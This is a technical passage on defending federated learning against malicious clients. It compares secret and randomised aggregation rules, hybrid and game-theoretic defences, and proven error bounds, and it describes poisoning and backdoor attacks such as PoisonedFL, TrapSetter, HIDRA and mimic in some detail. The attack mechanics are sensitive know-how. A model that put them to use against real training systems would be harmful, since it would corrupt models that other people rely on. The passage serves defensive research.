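Xie and colleagues found almost no such effect for PoisonedFL on Fashion-MNIST, where the attack remained effective as they varied the share of clients selected per round from 1% to 100%. Its fixed direction probably helps, because whatever part of the malicious change survives one round adds to the next. But a sixth of all clients in their experiment were fake. Even when the server selected only about 14 clients per round, at least one was fake in about nine rounds out of ten, so the attacker missed few global models.

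The attacker described earlier, with 1,000 phones in a population of ten million, would see only about one global model in ten, and two in a row about once in a hundred rounds. PoisonedFL needs consecutive models to set the size of its updates. ChamP needs only one model at a time, but nine or ten rounds of honest training may have hidden the effect of the attacker's last update before it sees another model. Neither attack's published tests cover these conditions.

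PoisonedFL is hard to carry out in cross-silo training, because a group of hospitals would not admit hundreds of fake members. ChamP, however, needs only one dishonest participant among ten, and that participant receives every global model.

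## Keeping the aggregation rule secret or choosing it at random

An attack tailored to one aggregation rule often does little against another, so a server can benefit from keeping attackers unsure which rule it will use. It could keep one rule secret, or it could draw a rule at random each round, after the updates have arrived, from a public or secret pool. Only the public pool satisfies Kerckhoffs's principle, because only the latest draw has to stay secret.

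### A game with two rules and two attacks

Suppose the server can use rule A or rule B, and the attacker can send attack a or attack b. The table gives the accuracy lost, in percentage points.

| | Server uses A | Server uses B |
|---|---|---|
| Attack a | 40 | 5 |
| Attack b | 10 | 30 |

Suppose the attacker knows which rule the server uses. If the server always uses A, the attacker sends a and the server loses 40 points. If it always uses B, the attacker sends b and the server loses 30 points, so B is the best fixed public rule.

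Now let the server draw A with probability $p$ in each round. The average losses are

$$\text{attack a: } 40p + 5(1-p) = 5 + 35p, \qquad \text{attack b: } 10p + 30(1-p) = 30 - 20p .$$

Both attacks do the same damage at $p = 5/11$, about 20.9 points. The server can publish this probability, because an attacker that knows it still can't do more damage.

Hiding the probability would not lower the loss the server can guarantee. An attacker that sends a with probability 4/11 and b with probability 7/11 does an average of 20.9 points of damage whether the server uses A or B, so no method of choosing between the rules, however secret, can guarantee a smaller loss. The minimax theorem, which John von Neumann proved in 1928, states that the smallest average loss one side can guarantee equals the largest average gain the other can guarantee when each side has finitely many options and one side's loss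 is the other's gain. A hidden probability could still help against an attacker that plays badly. If the attacker always sent a, the server could use B and lose only 5 points, but it would have to know the attacker's habit.

The server must still keep the draw itself secret until it has received the updates. If an attacker learned each draw in advance, the server would lose 40 points when it drew A and 30 when it drew B, an average of 34.5.

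A server that draws its rule at random once and then keeps it eventually has the same problem. If the attacker can see the damage it does, a single round of attack a reveals the rule, since the loss is either 40 or 5 depending on the rule. In *Understanding Byzantine Robustness in Federated Learning with A Black-box Server*, Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2024) studied servers that hide their rules. They recommend changing the rule every round because attackers could identify a fixed one by trying different attacks.

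| What the server does | Average loss per round |
|---|---|
| Always uses B, publicly | 30 |
| Draws once with $p = 5/11$, before the attacker identifies the rule | 20.9 |
| Draws once with $p = 5/11$, after the attacker identifies the rule | 34.5 |
| Draws every round with $p = 5/11$, publicly | 20.9 |
| Draws every round with equal odds, publicly | 22.5 |

Over a long training run, a secret fixed rule can therefore be worse than a public one if the server's operator would have considered the secret rule too risky to use openly.

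### MixTailor's public pool

*MixTailor* (Ramezani-Kebrya, Tabrizian and colleagues, 2022) proposed a server that draws one of $M$ aggregation rules each round with equal probability. The attacker may know the server's code and data, the pool of rules, and every honest update, but cannot predict the server's random numbers.

They proved a condition on how many rules an attack may break. A rule counts as broken if its average output points away from the direction that would improve the model. Suppose an attack breaks $q$ of the $M$ rules. Let $\beta$ be the weakest push in the right direction from any surviving rule, measured as the dot product of the rule's average output with the true gradient. Let $\lambda$ be the greatest length of a broken rule's average output and $L$ the greatest length of the true gradient, so that a broken rule can push the wrong way by at most $\lambda L$. The average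 push is then at least

$$\frac{M-q}{M}\,\beta - \frac{q}{M}\,\lambda L ,$$

which is positive when

$$\frac{M}{q} > 1 + \frac{\lambda L}{\beta} .$$

If a broken rule can push the model as hard as the weakest surviving rule, the defence tolerates an attack that breaks fewer than half of the rules. If a broken rule can push three times as hard, the defence tolerates fewer than a quarter, which is at most 15 rules in a pool of 64.

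If the condition is met, the model moves in the right direction on average, but it can still lose a lot of accuracy. The condition also becomes harder to meet as training goes on, because the true gradient shrinks towards zero as the model approaches its optimum, and $\beta$ shrinks with it.

The pool had 64 rules, 16 in each of four families: Krum, the coordinate-wise median, Bulyan, and the geometric median (the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates). Rules within a family differed in the norm used to measure length and distance.

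The tests used 12 clients, two of them malicious. The attacker averaged the honest gradients, reversed the result and multiplied it by a factor $\varepsilon$. A small factor such as 0.1 defeats Krum, while a factor of 10 is meant to defeat the median. On handwritten digits, MixTailor came within 2 points of the accuracy of an ideal server that averages only the ten honest gradients, whichever factor the attacker used.

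Ramezani-Kebrya and colleagues also tested an adaptive attacker, which chose the most harmful of four factors in every round:

| Server | Accuracy on handwritten digits |
|---|---|
| Average of honest gradients only | 97.6–97.7% |
| MixTailor | 91.8–92.6% |
| Median | 85–87% |
| Krum | 83–85% |

This comparison favours MixTailor. Against Krum and the median, the attacker simulated the rule the server used. Against MixTailor, it drew one rule at random from the pool, usually a different rule from the one the server drew, and chose the most harmful factor for that rule. A better attacker would have averaged the harm over all 64 rules for each factor. That takes 256 simulated aggregations per round, or about 1.3 seconds at the average running time that Ramezani-Kebrya and colleagues report. They used the weaker attacker so that it would need about as much computation as the attacks on Krum and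 the median.

The MixTailor paper also acknowledges that, under each attack, some rule in the pool did better than MixTailor. The same is true of the two-by-two game, where B alone beats any mixture against attack a. Randomising protects a server that doesn't know which attack is coming, but it is less accurate than choosing the best rule for a known attack. Removing the whole Bulyan family from the pool raised accuracy by about 2 points under both attacks tested.

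### What a secret pool adds

Zhao, Xie and colleagues argue that secrecy gives a server more protection than random draws alone. Their measure of damage, $\alpha_{i,j}$, describes how far attack $i$ can move the result of rule $j$ from the honest average, relative to the spread of the honest updates. If the pool is public, an attacker can test every attack on every rule at home and send the one with the highest average damage. If the pool is secret, the attacker has to choose its attack by some other method. Let $D_i$ be the average of $\alpha_{i,j}$ over the server's draws, and let $a_i$ be the probability that the attacker chooses attack $i$. Their argument then comes down to

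$$\sum_i a_i D_i \le \max_i D_i .$$

They summarise this as a fall in damage from a maximum to an expectation.

The inequality holds only because an average can never exceed its largest value. The two sides are equal if the attacker chooses the best attack, so the inequality doesn't guarantee the server any gain. In the two-by-two game with equal odds, attack a does 22.5 points of damage and attack b does 20. An attacker that tosses a coin to choose between them does 21.25 on average, so hiding the odds reduces the damage by 1.25 points. With the server's best odds, both attacks do 20.9 points of damage, and hiding the odds makes no difference. Most of the improvement over a fixed public rule comes from drawing the rule at random, which the server can also do from a public pool.

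Their experiments used 200 clients, of which 2.5% to 10% were malicious, and the server sampled 20% of the clients each round. At 2.5%, only five clients were malicious, so about a third of the rounds would have included none of them. The pool contained Krum, median, trimmed mean and Bulyan. Against attacks tailored to these rules, the server lost less accuracy with a secret pool than with a public one, on both handwritten characters and CIFAR-10. The advantage persisted with 500 and 1,000 clients and at three levels of heterogeneity.

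This result measures how much an attacker loses by not choosing its attack well. In the public case, the attacker sent whichever attack did the most damage to the pool as a whole. An attacker facing a secret pool could guess that it contains these four rules, which are among the best known in the field, and choose the same attack.

Zhao, Xie and colleagues also tested three attacks that are not tailored to the aggregation rule: random noise, label flipping and the attack from *A Little Is Enough*. Choosing a rule at random protected against these about as well as using a fixed rule. They did not test the stronger Min-Max and Min-Sum attacks.

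The most successful server in their study drew its rules at random, with higher odds for some than others. It trained on a small trusted dataset to produce its own update, applied every rule to the round's updates, and favoured the rules whose results most resembled its own. Part of its advantage therefore comes from the trusted data, which a server with a public pool of rules could also use.

### Attacks that hurt every rule

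Drawing the rule at random helps only when different attacks work best against different rules. If the attacker in the two-by-two game had a third attack, c, that made the server lose 25 points under either A or B, the server could lose at least 25 points however it drew. The advantage of drawing at random over always using B would fall from 9.1 points to 5. If the server lost 30 points to attack c under both rules, drawing at random would gain nothing.

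Ramezani-Kebrya and colleagues describe how an attacker would search for an attack that works whichever rule is drawn. For each candidate set of malicious updates, the attacker finds the rule whose result points closest to the honest direction. The attacker then picks the set for which this closest result is furthest from the honest direction. If that result points backwards, so do the results of all the other rules, and the draw makes no difference. The researchers note that the search is computationally hard in general and that such an attack may not exist.

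However, an attacker may not need to know which rule the server is using. PoisonedFL reduced the CIFAR-10 model to random guessing under Multi-Krum, median, trimmed mean and norm bounding, so choosing randomly among those four each round would probably not have helped.

The rules within each of MixTailor's four families differ only slightly, and the ordinary coordinate-wise median doesn't measure distances, so it is unclear how changing the norm would alter it. If an attack that breaks one version of Krum also breaks the other 15, and the same holds in the other families, the pool behaves like four rules instead of 64. An attack that breaks one family then has $M/q = 4$, which meets the condition only if a broken rule can push less than three times as hard as the weakest surviving one. An attack that breaks two families has $M/q = 2$.

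A pool can also include a bad rule. Fang and colleagues measured error rates for a digit classifier under three rules. When the attacker knows the rule and sends the more damaging of two attacks, the error is 70% under Krum, 25% under trimmed mean and 20% under the median. Suppose the server picks among the three with equal odds and the resulting error is the average of the three separate runs. The attack built for Krum then produces an error of about 34%, 14 points worse than using the median openly. With the best odds, the server uses the median in 28 rounds out of 29 and Krum in the other, which gives 19.8%, a fifth of a point better than the median alone.

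### Many rounds

Training lasts hundreds or thousands of rounds, so an attacker can try each attack repeatedly and learn which does more damage on average, even if the server hides its pool and its odds. With equal odds in the two-by-two game, attack a does 2.5 points more damage on average than attack b, but the damage in a single round can be anything from 5 to 40 points. The attacker would need about 260 trials of each attack to notice the difference reliably, even if it could measure the damage exactly. If the server uses the best odds, the two attacks do equal damage on average.

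Changing the aggregation rule between rounds can also interrupt an attack. Zhao, Xie and colleagues suggest that an attack that succeeds only in some rounds has less chance to build up, because honest clients repair the damage in the other rounds. Changing the rule should therefore work best against attacks that need to succeed in many consecutive rounds.

With model replacement, a single accepted update can be enough to plant a backdoor, though later honest training may weaken it. Suppose only one rule in a pool of 64 would accept a particular backdoored update, and the attacker sends such an update every round. Within 200 rounds, the server has a 96% chance of drawing that rule at least once. MixTailor's condition concerns the server's average update over all the draws, so it doesn't protect against a single accepted update that plants a backdoor. Ramezani-Kebrya and colleagues exclude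 backdoors from their threat model and analyse only settings where one round of poisoning cannot change accuracy much.

### Choosing a rule after seeing the updates

A server can look at the updates before choosing a rule. In the two-by-two game, a server that could recognise the attack from the updates would answer attack a with rule B and attack b with rule A. It would lose at most 10 points, less than half the loss under the best random draw. Hybrid defences try to get this advantage by running several rules on the same updates.

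*Advancing Hybrid Defense for Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning* (Yue, Jin and colleagues, 2024) presents two hybrid defences. Hybrid-R applies every aggregation rule, tests each resulting model on a small reference dataset, and keeps the one with the lowest loss. Hybrid-NR needs no reference data. It applies every rule and passes the results to a final rule, FreqFed, which compares their broad patterns, groups similar ones and averages the largest group.

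They tested both with 30 clients on three tasks, against attackers with access to all the clients' data. Averaged over several attacks, the loss on CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST stayed well below 10 points even when 30% to 50% of the clients were malicious. The hybrids also remained robust when two groups of attackers used different methods at once or when the attackers switched methods between rounds. FreqFed on its own resisted two attacks when each was used alone, but failed when half of the malicious clients used one and half used the other.

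Yue and colleagues then designed an attack, TrapSetter, against their own defences. The attacker trains on its own data to predict the next honest global model, then searches nearby models for the one with the lowest accuracy. It sends updates that would move a plain average towards that model, varying their sizes at random so that they don't all look alike. When at least 30% of clients were malicious, TrapSetter lowered the hybrids' accuracy by 5 to 15 points more than earlier attacks did. The attacker doesn't simulate how the server chooses among its rules, and one that did might do even more damage.

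An attacker would need the reference data or something similar to run that simulation against Hybrid-R, because the server makes its choice without any randomness. Hybrid-R therefore relies on keeping the data secret, as MixTailor relies on keeping its random draw secret. The damage fell as the reference dataset grew.

Predicting which rule will do well takes less computation. *FedStrategist* (Haque, Kamal and Hossain, 2025) uses a learning algorithm to choose among plain averaging, the median and Krum each round. The choice depends on how much the updates vary in length, how well their directions agree, and the length of the average update. The algorithm's reward is the gain in accuracy on a small validation set minus a penalty for the computation the rule requires. The table gives final accuracy on CIFAR-10 when five of the 20 clients were malicious.

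| Clients' data | Attack | Average | Median | Krum | FedStrategist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very different | very long updates | 20.2% | 27.4% | 10.0% | 28.7% |
| Moderately different | updates of normal length | 39.4% | 33.3% | 21.4% | 38.8% |
| Similar | very long updates | 43.3% | 44.4% | 40.0% | 44.3% |

FedStrategist performed close to the best fixed rule in all three cases, which no single fixed rule did. In the second case, the attacker gave its updates the average length of honest ones, so the variation in lengths no longer revealed them. The algorithm chose plain averaging in 94% of rounds, and its good accuracy came mostly from leaving the model undefended against an attack that did little harm. Haque and colleagues interpret the result as a cautious policy that puts the model's integrity before its accuracy, which seems wrong given how rarely the algorithm chose a defence.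 They did not test attackers that manipulate several of the signals at once.

### Planning for the attacker's best response

Game-theoretic defences are designed to account for the attacker's reaction. In a Stackelberg game, one player commits to a strategy and the other chooses the best reply to it. A server that publishes the odds of using each aggregation rule is the player that commits first. In the two-by-two game, it loses 20.9 points, the same as if both sides chose at once, as long as it can commit to odds and not just to one rule.

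*A First Order Meta Stackelberg Method for Robust Federated Learning* (2023) applies this to a whole training run, with the server as leader and a single attacker controlling all the malicious clients. The server sees the global model but cannot tell which clients are malicious, while the attacker knows which of its own clients take part.

In a fuller version of the method, Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Meta Stackelberg Game*, train the server's strategy in a simulated federation before real training begins. If $\theta$ describes the server's strategy, $\xi$ the type of attack and $\phi$ the attacker's strategy, the basic problem is

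$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{\xi}\bigl[J_D(\theta, \phi^*_\xi, \xi)\bigr] \quad \text{where } \phi^*_\xi \text{ maximises } J_A(\theta, \phi, \xi),$$

with $J_D$ and $J_A$ the total rewards of the defender and the attacker over the run. For every strategy it considers, the server first works out the attacker's best reply. The simulated attackers know the server's strategy and improve their own by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to increase a reward. The server also plans to adjust its strategy during the early rounds of real training, 50 for handwritten digits and 100 for CIFAR-10, because the malicious updates reveal something about the type of attack.

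Li and colleagues report strong performance against untargeted attacks, backdoors, mixtures of the two, and adaptive attacks. The defence failed when they left out either the simulated training or the later adjustment. It needs a small sample of the clients' real data, which the server uses to generate more data for the simulation.

The training method provably approaches a point where neither side can gain much by changing its strategy slightly, but a large change might still help. The proof also assumes that whatever benefits the attacker harms the server. This is true of untargeted attacks, but a backdoor can succeed while the model's ordinary accuracy improves, so both sides may gain by the game's measures.

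The server also prepares for the best attackers it can train, on the assumption that weaker ones will do less damage. *A First Order Meta Stackelberg Method* makes the same argument for training against learned attacks. PoisonedFL gives reason to doubt this assumption, since it did more damage than several better-informed attacks.

A game with fewer options is easier to solve but covers fewer attackers. In *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory*, Wehbi, Arisdakessian and colleagues (2026) let the server choose how sensitive its detector is and the attacker choose what share of its data to poison. The server then weights each client by how unusual its updates look and how it has behaved in the past. On two sets of traffic-sign photographs, backdoors succeeded 1.1% to 11% of the time, compared with 23% to 76% under two earlier defences. Wehbi and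 colleagues regard model replacement as less realistic than repeatedly poisoning the data. Their game does not represent an attacker that writes its updates directly, which could keep the poisoned share high while shaping the update to look ordinary to the detector.

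## Guarantees that hold whatever the attacker knows

A defence does not have to predict how an attacker will behave. For some aggregation rules, researchers have proved a limit on the error that holds for every update the malicious clients could send. Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, define such a limit. Suppose $n$ clients send updates and at most $f$ of them are malicious. An aggregation rule $A$ is $(f,\kappa)$-robust if, for any vectors $\Delta_1,\dots,\Delta_n$ and any set $H$ of $n-f$ clients,

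$$\bigl\lVert A(\Delta_1,\dots,\Delta_n) - \bar\Delta_H \bigr\rVert^2 \;\le\; \kappa \cdot \frac{1}{n-f}\sum_{i\in H} \lVert \Delta_i - \bar\Delta_H \rVert^2 ,$$

where $\bar\Delta_H$ is the average update in $H$. If $H$ contains the honest clients, the squared error is at most $\kappa$ times the variance of their updates. The coefficient $\kappa$ depends on the rule and on $n$ and $f$, but not on the updates.

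Because the inequality holds "for any vectors", it assumes nothing about what the attacker knows. An attacker's knowledge can only affect which vectors it sends, and the inequality covers all of them. An attacker that has stolen the server's code and read every honest update can find the worst vectors, but the limit already allows for them. Because the inequality also holds for "any set", the server doesn't need to know which clients are honest.

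### The best reply to the trimmed mean

In the five-client example, the trimmed mean stays between 0.97 and 1.13 whatever the attacker sends. Raising one client's value never lowers the trimmed mean, so the attacker reaches these limits by sending a very large negative or positive number.

For the same reason, the best reply for any number of clients is the attack by Fang and colleagues, which places all the malicious values beyond the honest ones on one side. The attacker needs information only to choose the harmful direction for each parameter, not to choose the size of its values.

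The general theorem gives a much looser bound than the range of 0.97 to 1.13. The four honest values have an average of 1.05 and a variance of 0.0325. For one malicious client in five, Allouah and colleagues prove a coefficient of 2.67, which guarantees only that the result lies between 0.76 and 1.34.

The median has a similar guarantee, which *Giskard* (2026) extends to private aggregation. The system searches for the median by counting how many clients' values lie at or below a chosen point, then narrowing the range. Each client proves that its contribution to a count is 0 or 1, so $f$ malicious clients can change a count by at most $f$, even if they adapt their answers during the search. In the five-client example, the result therefore stays within the ordinary median's range of 1.0 to 1.1, apart from a small rounding error.

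### Comparing the coefficients

Allouah and colleagues derive coefficients for several rules. With $r = f/(n-2f)$, the coefficient is $6r(1+r)$ for the trimmed mean, $6(1+r)$ for a slightly modified Krum, and $4(1+r)^2$ for the coordinate-wise median. They also prove that no rule can have a coefficient below $r$. The table gives the values for 100 clients.

| Malicious clients | Trimmed mean | Krum | Median | Lowest possible |
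|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.06 | 6.06 | 4.08 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 0.84 | 6.75 | 5.06 | 0.13 |
| 40 | 36 | 18 | 36 | 2 |

With few malicious clients, the trimmed mean comes close to the honest average, but Krum and the median can be far from it even when nobody attacks. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020) give an example in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, where an odd number of clients alternately hold $+1$ and $-1$. The average is close to 0, but Krum and the median must return $+1$ or $-1$. They also trained a digit classifier on data with some digits much rarer than others, split unevenly among 20 honest clients. Plain averaging reached 98.8% accuracy, compared with 89.9% for Krum and 80.4% for the median, which largely ignored the rarer digits.

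Their remedy, bucketing, sorts the updates into small random groups, averages each group, and applies the robust rule to the averages. Groups of two halve the variance but can double the malicious share, because one malicious client contaminates its whole group. On the same data, bucketing raised accuracy under the median rule to 95.6%.

Allouah and colleagues object that an unlucky grouping can leave the server poorly protected. In their alternative, nearest-neighbour mixing, the server replaces each update with the average of the $n-f$ updates closest to it, including itself, and then applies the robust rule. If the rule had coefficient $\kappa$, the combination has a coefficient of at most

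$$\frac{8f}{n-f}(\kappa+1).$$

For the median with one malicious client in 100, mixing lowers the proven coefficient from 4.08 to 0.41. With ten malicious clients, the coefficient with mixing is 5.39, slightly worse than for the median alone. These coefficients are upper limits, so mixing may still help where it doesn't lower them.

It did help in their experiments on handwritten digits, where four of the 17 clients were malicious and each client had very different data. The table gives the lowest accuracy across five attacks. Without an attack, the model reached 98.0%.

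| Rule | Alone | With bucketing | With mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 10.2% | 36.1% | 70.1% |
| Median | 19.5% | 42.8% | 75.2% |
| Trimmed mean | 27.5% | 42.8% | 79.0% |

Each figure is the highest accuracy the model reached at any point in training, so some of the final models may have been less accurate. Every rule in the table has a proven guarantee, but even with mixing, the most damaging attack lowered accuracy by about 19 points under the best of them.

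### Why some error is unavoidable

A small example shows why no rule can have a coefficient of zero. Suppose four clients send 0, one sends 1, and the server knows that at most one is malicious. If the client that sent 1 is malicious, the honest updates are all 0 and don't vary, so a robust rule must return their average, 0. If one of the clients that sent 0 is malicious instead, the honest values are 0, 0, 0 and 1, and their average is 0.25. The server receives the same five numbers in both cases, so it must still return 0. Its squared error is then 0.0625, one third of the honest variance of 0.1875, which equals the lower limit $f/(n-2f)$.

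The malicious client in the second case only sent the same value as three honest clients, which made a fifth client's genuine data look like an attack. Karimireddy and colleagues turned this into an attack called mimic, in which every malicious client copies one honest client. With five malicious clients out of 25 and different digits on different clients, the attack reduced accuracy to 37% under Krum and 64% under the median, while accuracy under plain averaging stayed at 93%.

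Karimireddy and colleagues proved that for any training algorithm, including randomised ones, there are honest clients' loss functions for which the final squared gradient norm is at least a constant times $\delta G^2$. Here $\delta$ is the malicious share of clients and $G^2$ bounds how much honest clients' gradients differ. More rounds or computation cannot remove this error, because the server cannot tell a client with unusual data from a malicious one.

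### From one round to a trained model

Allouah and colleagues need further assumptions to turn a limit on one round's error into a guarantee about training. Each honest client computes its gradient on all its data, and the server moves the model in the opposite direction to the aggregate of the gradients it receives. Fewer than half the clients in any round may be malicious. The average honest loss $F$ must be smooth, meaning that moving the model changes the gradient by at most $L$ times the distance moved. Heterogeneity must also be bounded, so that for every possible model, the honest gradients' average squared distance from their mean is at most $G^2$.

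After $T$ rounds with a learning rate of $1/L$, the server selects the model $\hat w$ at which the aggregate was shortest. This model satisfies

$$\lVert \nabla F(\hat w) \rVert^2 \;\le\; 4\kappa G^2 + \frac{4L\,(F(w_0) - F^*)}{T},$$

where $w_0$ is the initial model and $F^*$ is the lowest possible loss. A gradient of zero means that no small change to the model would noticeably reduce the honest loss. The last term shrinks as training continues, but $4\kappa G^2$ remains, and so acts as a floor on what the theorem can promise. For rules whose $\kappa$ is proportional to $f/n$, the floor matches the lower bound up to a constant factor.

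That constant can be large in practice. With trimmed mean and ten malicious clients in 100, the theorem guarantees only that the honest gradient will shrink to about 1.8 times $G$. With one malicious client, the bound is half of $G$. Neither figure translates directly into accuracy. The server cannot measure $G$ reliably because it doesn't know which clients are honest.

A fixed $G$ may not even exist. Ruan, Wang and Liu (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD*, note that the assumption fails for simple least-squares regression, where differences between clients' gradients can grow without limit as the model moves away from the optimum. They instead let the squared differences reach $G^2 + B^2\lVert\nabla F\rVert^2$, so that clients may disagree more while the average gradient is large. The floor is then proportional to

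$$\frac{\kappa G^2}{1-\kappa B^2},$$

and they prove that the training methods they study cannot avoid it. The guarantee disappears as $\kappa B^2$ approaches 1. For trimmed mean with ten malicious clients in 100, $B$ must be below about 1.09.

The floor vanishes if one model suits every honest client perfectly, because $G$ is then zero. Karimireddy and colleagues proved that training can reach such a model despite malicious clients, provided $B$ is small enough. The honest gradients shrink together as training approaches that model, so any gradient that doesn't shrink stands out. They argue that large neural networks usually have enough parameters to suit every honest client. This seems doubtful for a keyboard model, since two people may type different words after the same phrase, and no single prediction suits both.

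Clients can also share less of the model. In *Byzantine-Robust Federated Representation Learning* (2026), they jointly train the part that extracts features, and each client fits its own final part. Under the paper's assumptions, honest gradients for the shared part become more alike as training proceeds, so a fixed difference between the clients' full models no longer determines the minimum error.

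Privacy requirements add to the unavoidable error. *Optimal Byzantine-resilient Federated Learning with User-level Differential Privacy* (2026) considers systems in which the trained model must reveal very little about whether any one client took part. Even without malicious clients, its lower bound on the error is proportional to the number of parameters and inversely proportional to the square of the number of clients. Collecting more data from each client doesn't lower the bound.

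### Small errors over many rounds

Clients usually compute gradients on small random batches of their data, which adds noise. An attacker can hide a small bias within this noise and repeat it every round. Suppose one parameter's gradient is off by 0.1 each round. After 10,000 rounds, the errors add up to about 10 if their signs are random, because they partly cancel, but to 1,000 if the sign never changes. PoisonedFL exploits the same effect by keeping its direction fixed.

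For a loss of $\tfrac{\mu}{2}x^2$, the true gradient $\mu x$ grows as the parameter drifts from the optimum, so a constant gradient bias $b$ moves the parameter only until the two balance. This happens at a distance of $b/\mu$ from the optimum, where the extra loss is $b^2/(2\mu)$. When the loss is nearly flat, $\mu$ is small, so even a small bias can move the parameter far.

Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020) proved in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* that, in some tasks, any aggregation rule without memory leaves the loss above its minimum by at least a constant times $\delta\sigma^2/\mu$, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the gradient noise. This holds even if all clients draw their data from the same source. The result covers Krum, the median and the trimmed mean, because none of them takes a client's earlier updates into account.

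The defence they propose is momentum, a running average that each client keeps of its own gradients. In round $t$, the client computes a gradient $g_t$ and sends

$$m_t = (1-\beta)\,g_t + \beta\, m_{t-1}.$$

Suppose honest gradients have a standard deviation of 1 and the attacker adds a bias of 0.3. In a single round, the bias is well within the honest noise. With $\beta = 0.99$, averaging reduces the honest standard deviation to about 0.07 but leaves a constant bias at 0.3, which is now more than four standard deviations. A malicious client can send anything instead of a real average, but it has to hide among honest updates that are now much closer together.

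Momentum can remove the floor caused by noise, and the proof holds even if the attacker sees everything the honest clients compute. It cannot remove the floor caused by heterogeneity, because a client with unusual data is still unusual after averaging. Ruan and colleagues proved that both floors are unavoidable without momentum and that the heterogeneity floor remains with it.

The proof also assumes that the same clients are malicious throughout training. Karimireddy and colleagues show that if the malicious set can change each round, their lower bound applies to every algorithm, with or without memory. They suggest registering participants in advance, which is easy for a group of hospitals. Registration is less useful for phones, because most take part only once and so have no past gradients to average.

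Phones can also reduce noise by taking more training steps before they report. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (2024) finds that more local steps can reduce the remaining error, because each honest update then averages many noisy gradients.

Karimireddy and colleagues also proposed centred clipping, which limits how far each client's vector can lie from the previous round's aggregate. They prove that if the fraction $\delta$ of malicious clients is at most 0.1, the rule's squared error eventually falls to at most $4000\,\delta\rho^2$, where $\rho^2$ limits the expected squared distance between two honest vectors. At $\delta = 0.1$ the bound is $400\rho^2$, which would permit far more damage than they observed in their experiments. They did not try to find the best constant.

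### Large models

An error limit can also become weak when a model has many parameters. *Attacking Byzantine Robust Aggregation in High Dimensions* calls the median and trimmed mean weak rules because their worst error grows with $\sqrt{d}$ for a model with $d$ parameters. Allouah and colleagues' coefficients $\kappa$ for the same rules do not depend on $d$, but the two results are compatible because they measure variation among honest clients differently. If a million parameters vary independently with variance 1, the variance in any one direction is 1, but the total variance is a million. Allouah and colleagues multiply $\kappa$ by the total variance, so their error limit still grows with $d$ through the variance.

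Strong rules reweight updates until no direction varies too much. This limits the error to a multiple of the largest standard deviation in any single direction, regardless of $d$. The rules require finding the direction in which the updates vary most, and an exact search takes time proportional to $d^3$, or about 150 seconds on one processor core for 10,000 parameters. Implementers therefore split the update into chunks of perhaps 1,000 parameters and apply the rule to each chunk.

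Processing the parameters in chunks gives the attacker a separate error allowance in each chunk. A million parameters make 1,000 chunks, and if the attacker achieves the same error in each, the total error is $\sqrt{1000}$, or about 32, times as large as in one chunk. The HIDRA attack does this, and when it corrupted a fifth of the vectors, accuracy fell in several cases from over 80% to below 10%. Earlier attacks reduced it by less than 5%. The original theorem is still true, but it does not cover the chunked calculation that the server performed.

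Some of the same researchers later developed a faster method, RandEigen, described in *A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator* (Lee, Kolluri and colleagues, 2025). It uses random numbers to approximate the direction of greatest variance, so it can process the whole update at once. It stops removing outliers when the variance settles, so there is no fixed threshold for an attacker to target. The attacker may know everything except the server's random draws. RandEigen withstood ten attacks, including HIDRA, and reduced accuracy by at most 2% when there was no attack.

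The proof for RandEigen requires fewer than one client in twelve to be malicious, although RandEigen also worked in tests where a fifth of clients were. HIDRA failed against RandEigen, but it targets deterministic rules, so this is little evidence of how RandEigen would perform against an attack tailored to it. If more than a twelfth of its clients were malicious, a server facing such an attack would have to rely on test results, because the proof's guarantee would not apply.

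Clients can also send predictions instead of millions of parameters. In Chang, Shejwalkar and colleagues' *Cronus* (2019), each client sends its model's predictions on a public set of unlabelled examples, the server combines these robustly, and each client then trains its own model to match the combined predictions. In their tests, the strongest attack reduced accuracy by between 1.3 and 2.1 points on four datasets. The method needs public data that resemble the clients' own, and Shejwalkar and colleagues report that such methods lose considerable accuracy in cross-device training when clients' data differ.

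### A malicious majority by chance

All these guarantees require a limit on the number of malicious clients in each round. Choosing the aggregation rule at random doesn't remove this condition, since Ramezani-Kebrya and colleagues also assume the server knows such a limit. But when a server samples its clients, the number of malicious clients in a round can exceed the limit by chance.

Suppose 10% of a very large population is malicious and the server samples 10 clients per round. The chance that at least half of them are malicious is

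$$\sum_{j=5}^{10} \binom{10}{j}\, 0.1^{\,j}\; 0.9^{\,10-j} \approx 0.16\%.$$

Over 1,000 rounds, the chance that this happens at least once is $1 - (1-0.0016)^{1000}$, or about 80%.

With 10 clients in a round, the trimmed mean can remove at most four values at each end. If five clients send an enormous value, the server averages the largest honest value with one malicious value, so the attacker can move the result as far as it likes. The attacker doesn't need to know which rounds will include five malicious clients. It can send extreme updates in every round, and the server will discard them until one does.

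A server that accepts this risk can trim more values to make an overrun less likely, but this weakens the guarantee in ordinary rounds, as the table shows for the same sample of 10.

| Values trimmed at each end | Rounds with too many malicious clients | Proven coefficient $\kappa$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26% | 0.84 |
| 2 | 7% | 2.67 |
| 3 | 1.3% | 7.88 |
| 4 | 0.16% | 36 |

Larger samples make a malicious majority much less likely. If 10% of the population is malicious, a sample of 20 clients has about a 0.0007% chance of including at least ten malicious ones in any round, or 0.7% over 1,000 rounds. Cross-device systems typically select at least 50 clients per round, so a malicious majority is very unlikely with the same 10%. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* derives a minimum sample size for keeping the number of malicious clients below a chosen limit with a given probability. The convergence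 theorem by Zhao, Xie and colleagues also covers sampled clients, but it assumes that fewer than half are malicious in every round.

### Why a small error can still hide a backdoor

The convergence theorems concern the average loss on honest clients' data. If no honest client has an image with the attacker's trigger, a backdoored model can fit that data as well as a clean one. The gradient of the average loss can then be zero, which fully satisfies the theorems' guarantee, while the model misclassifies every image with the trigger.

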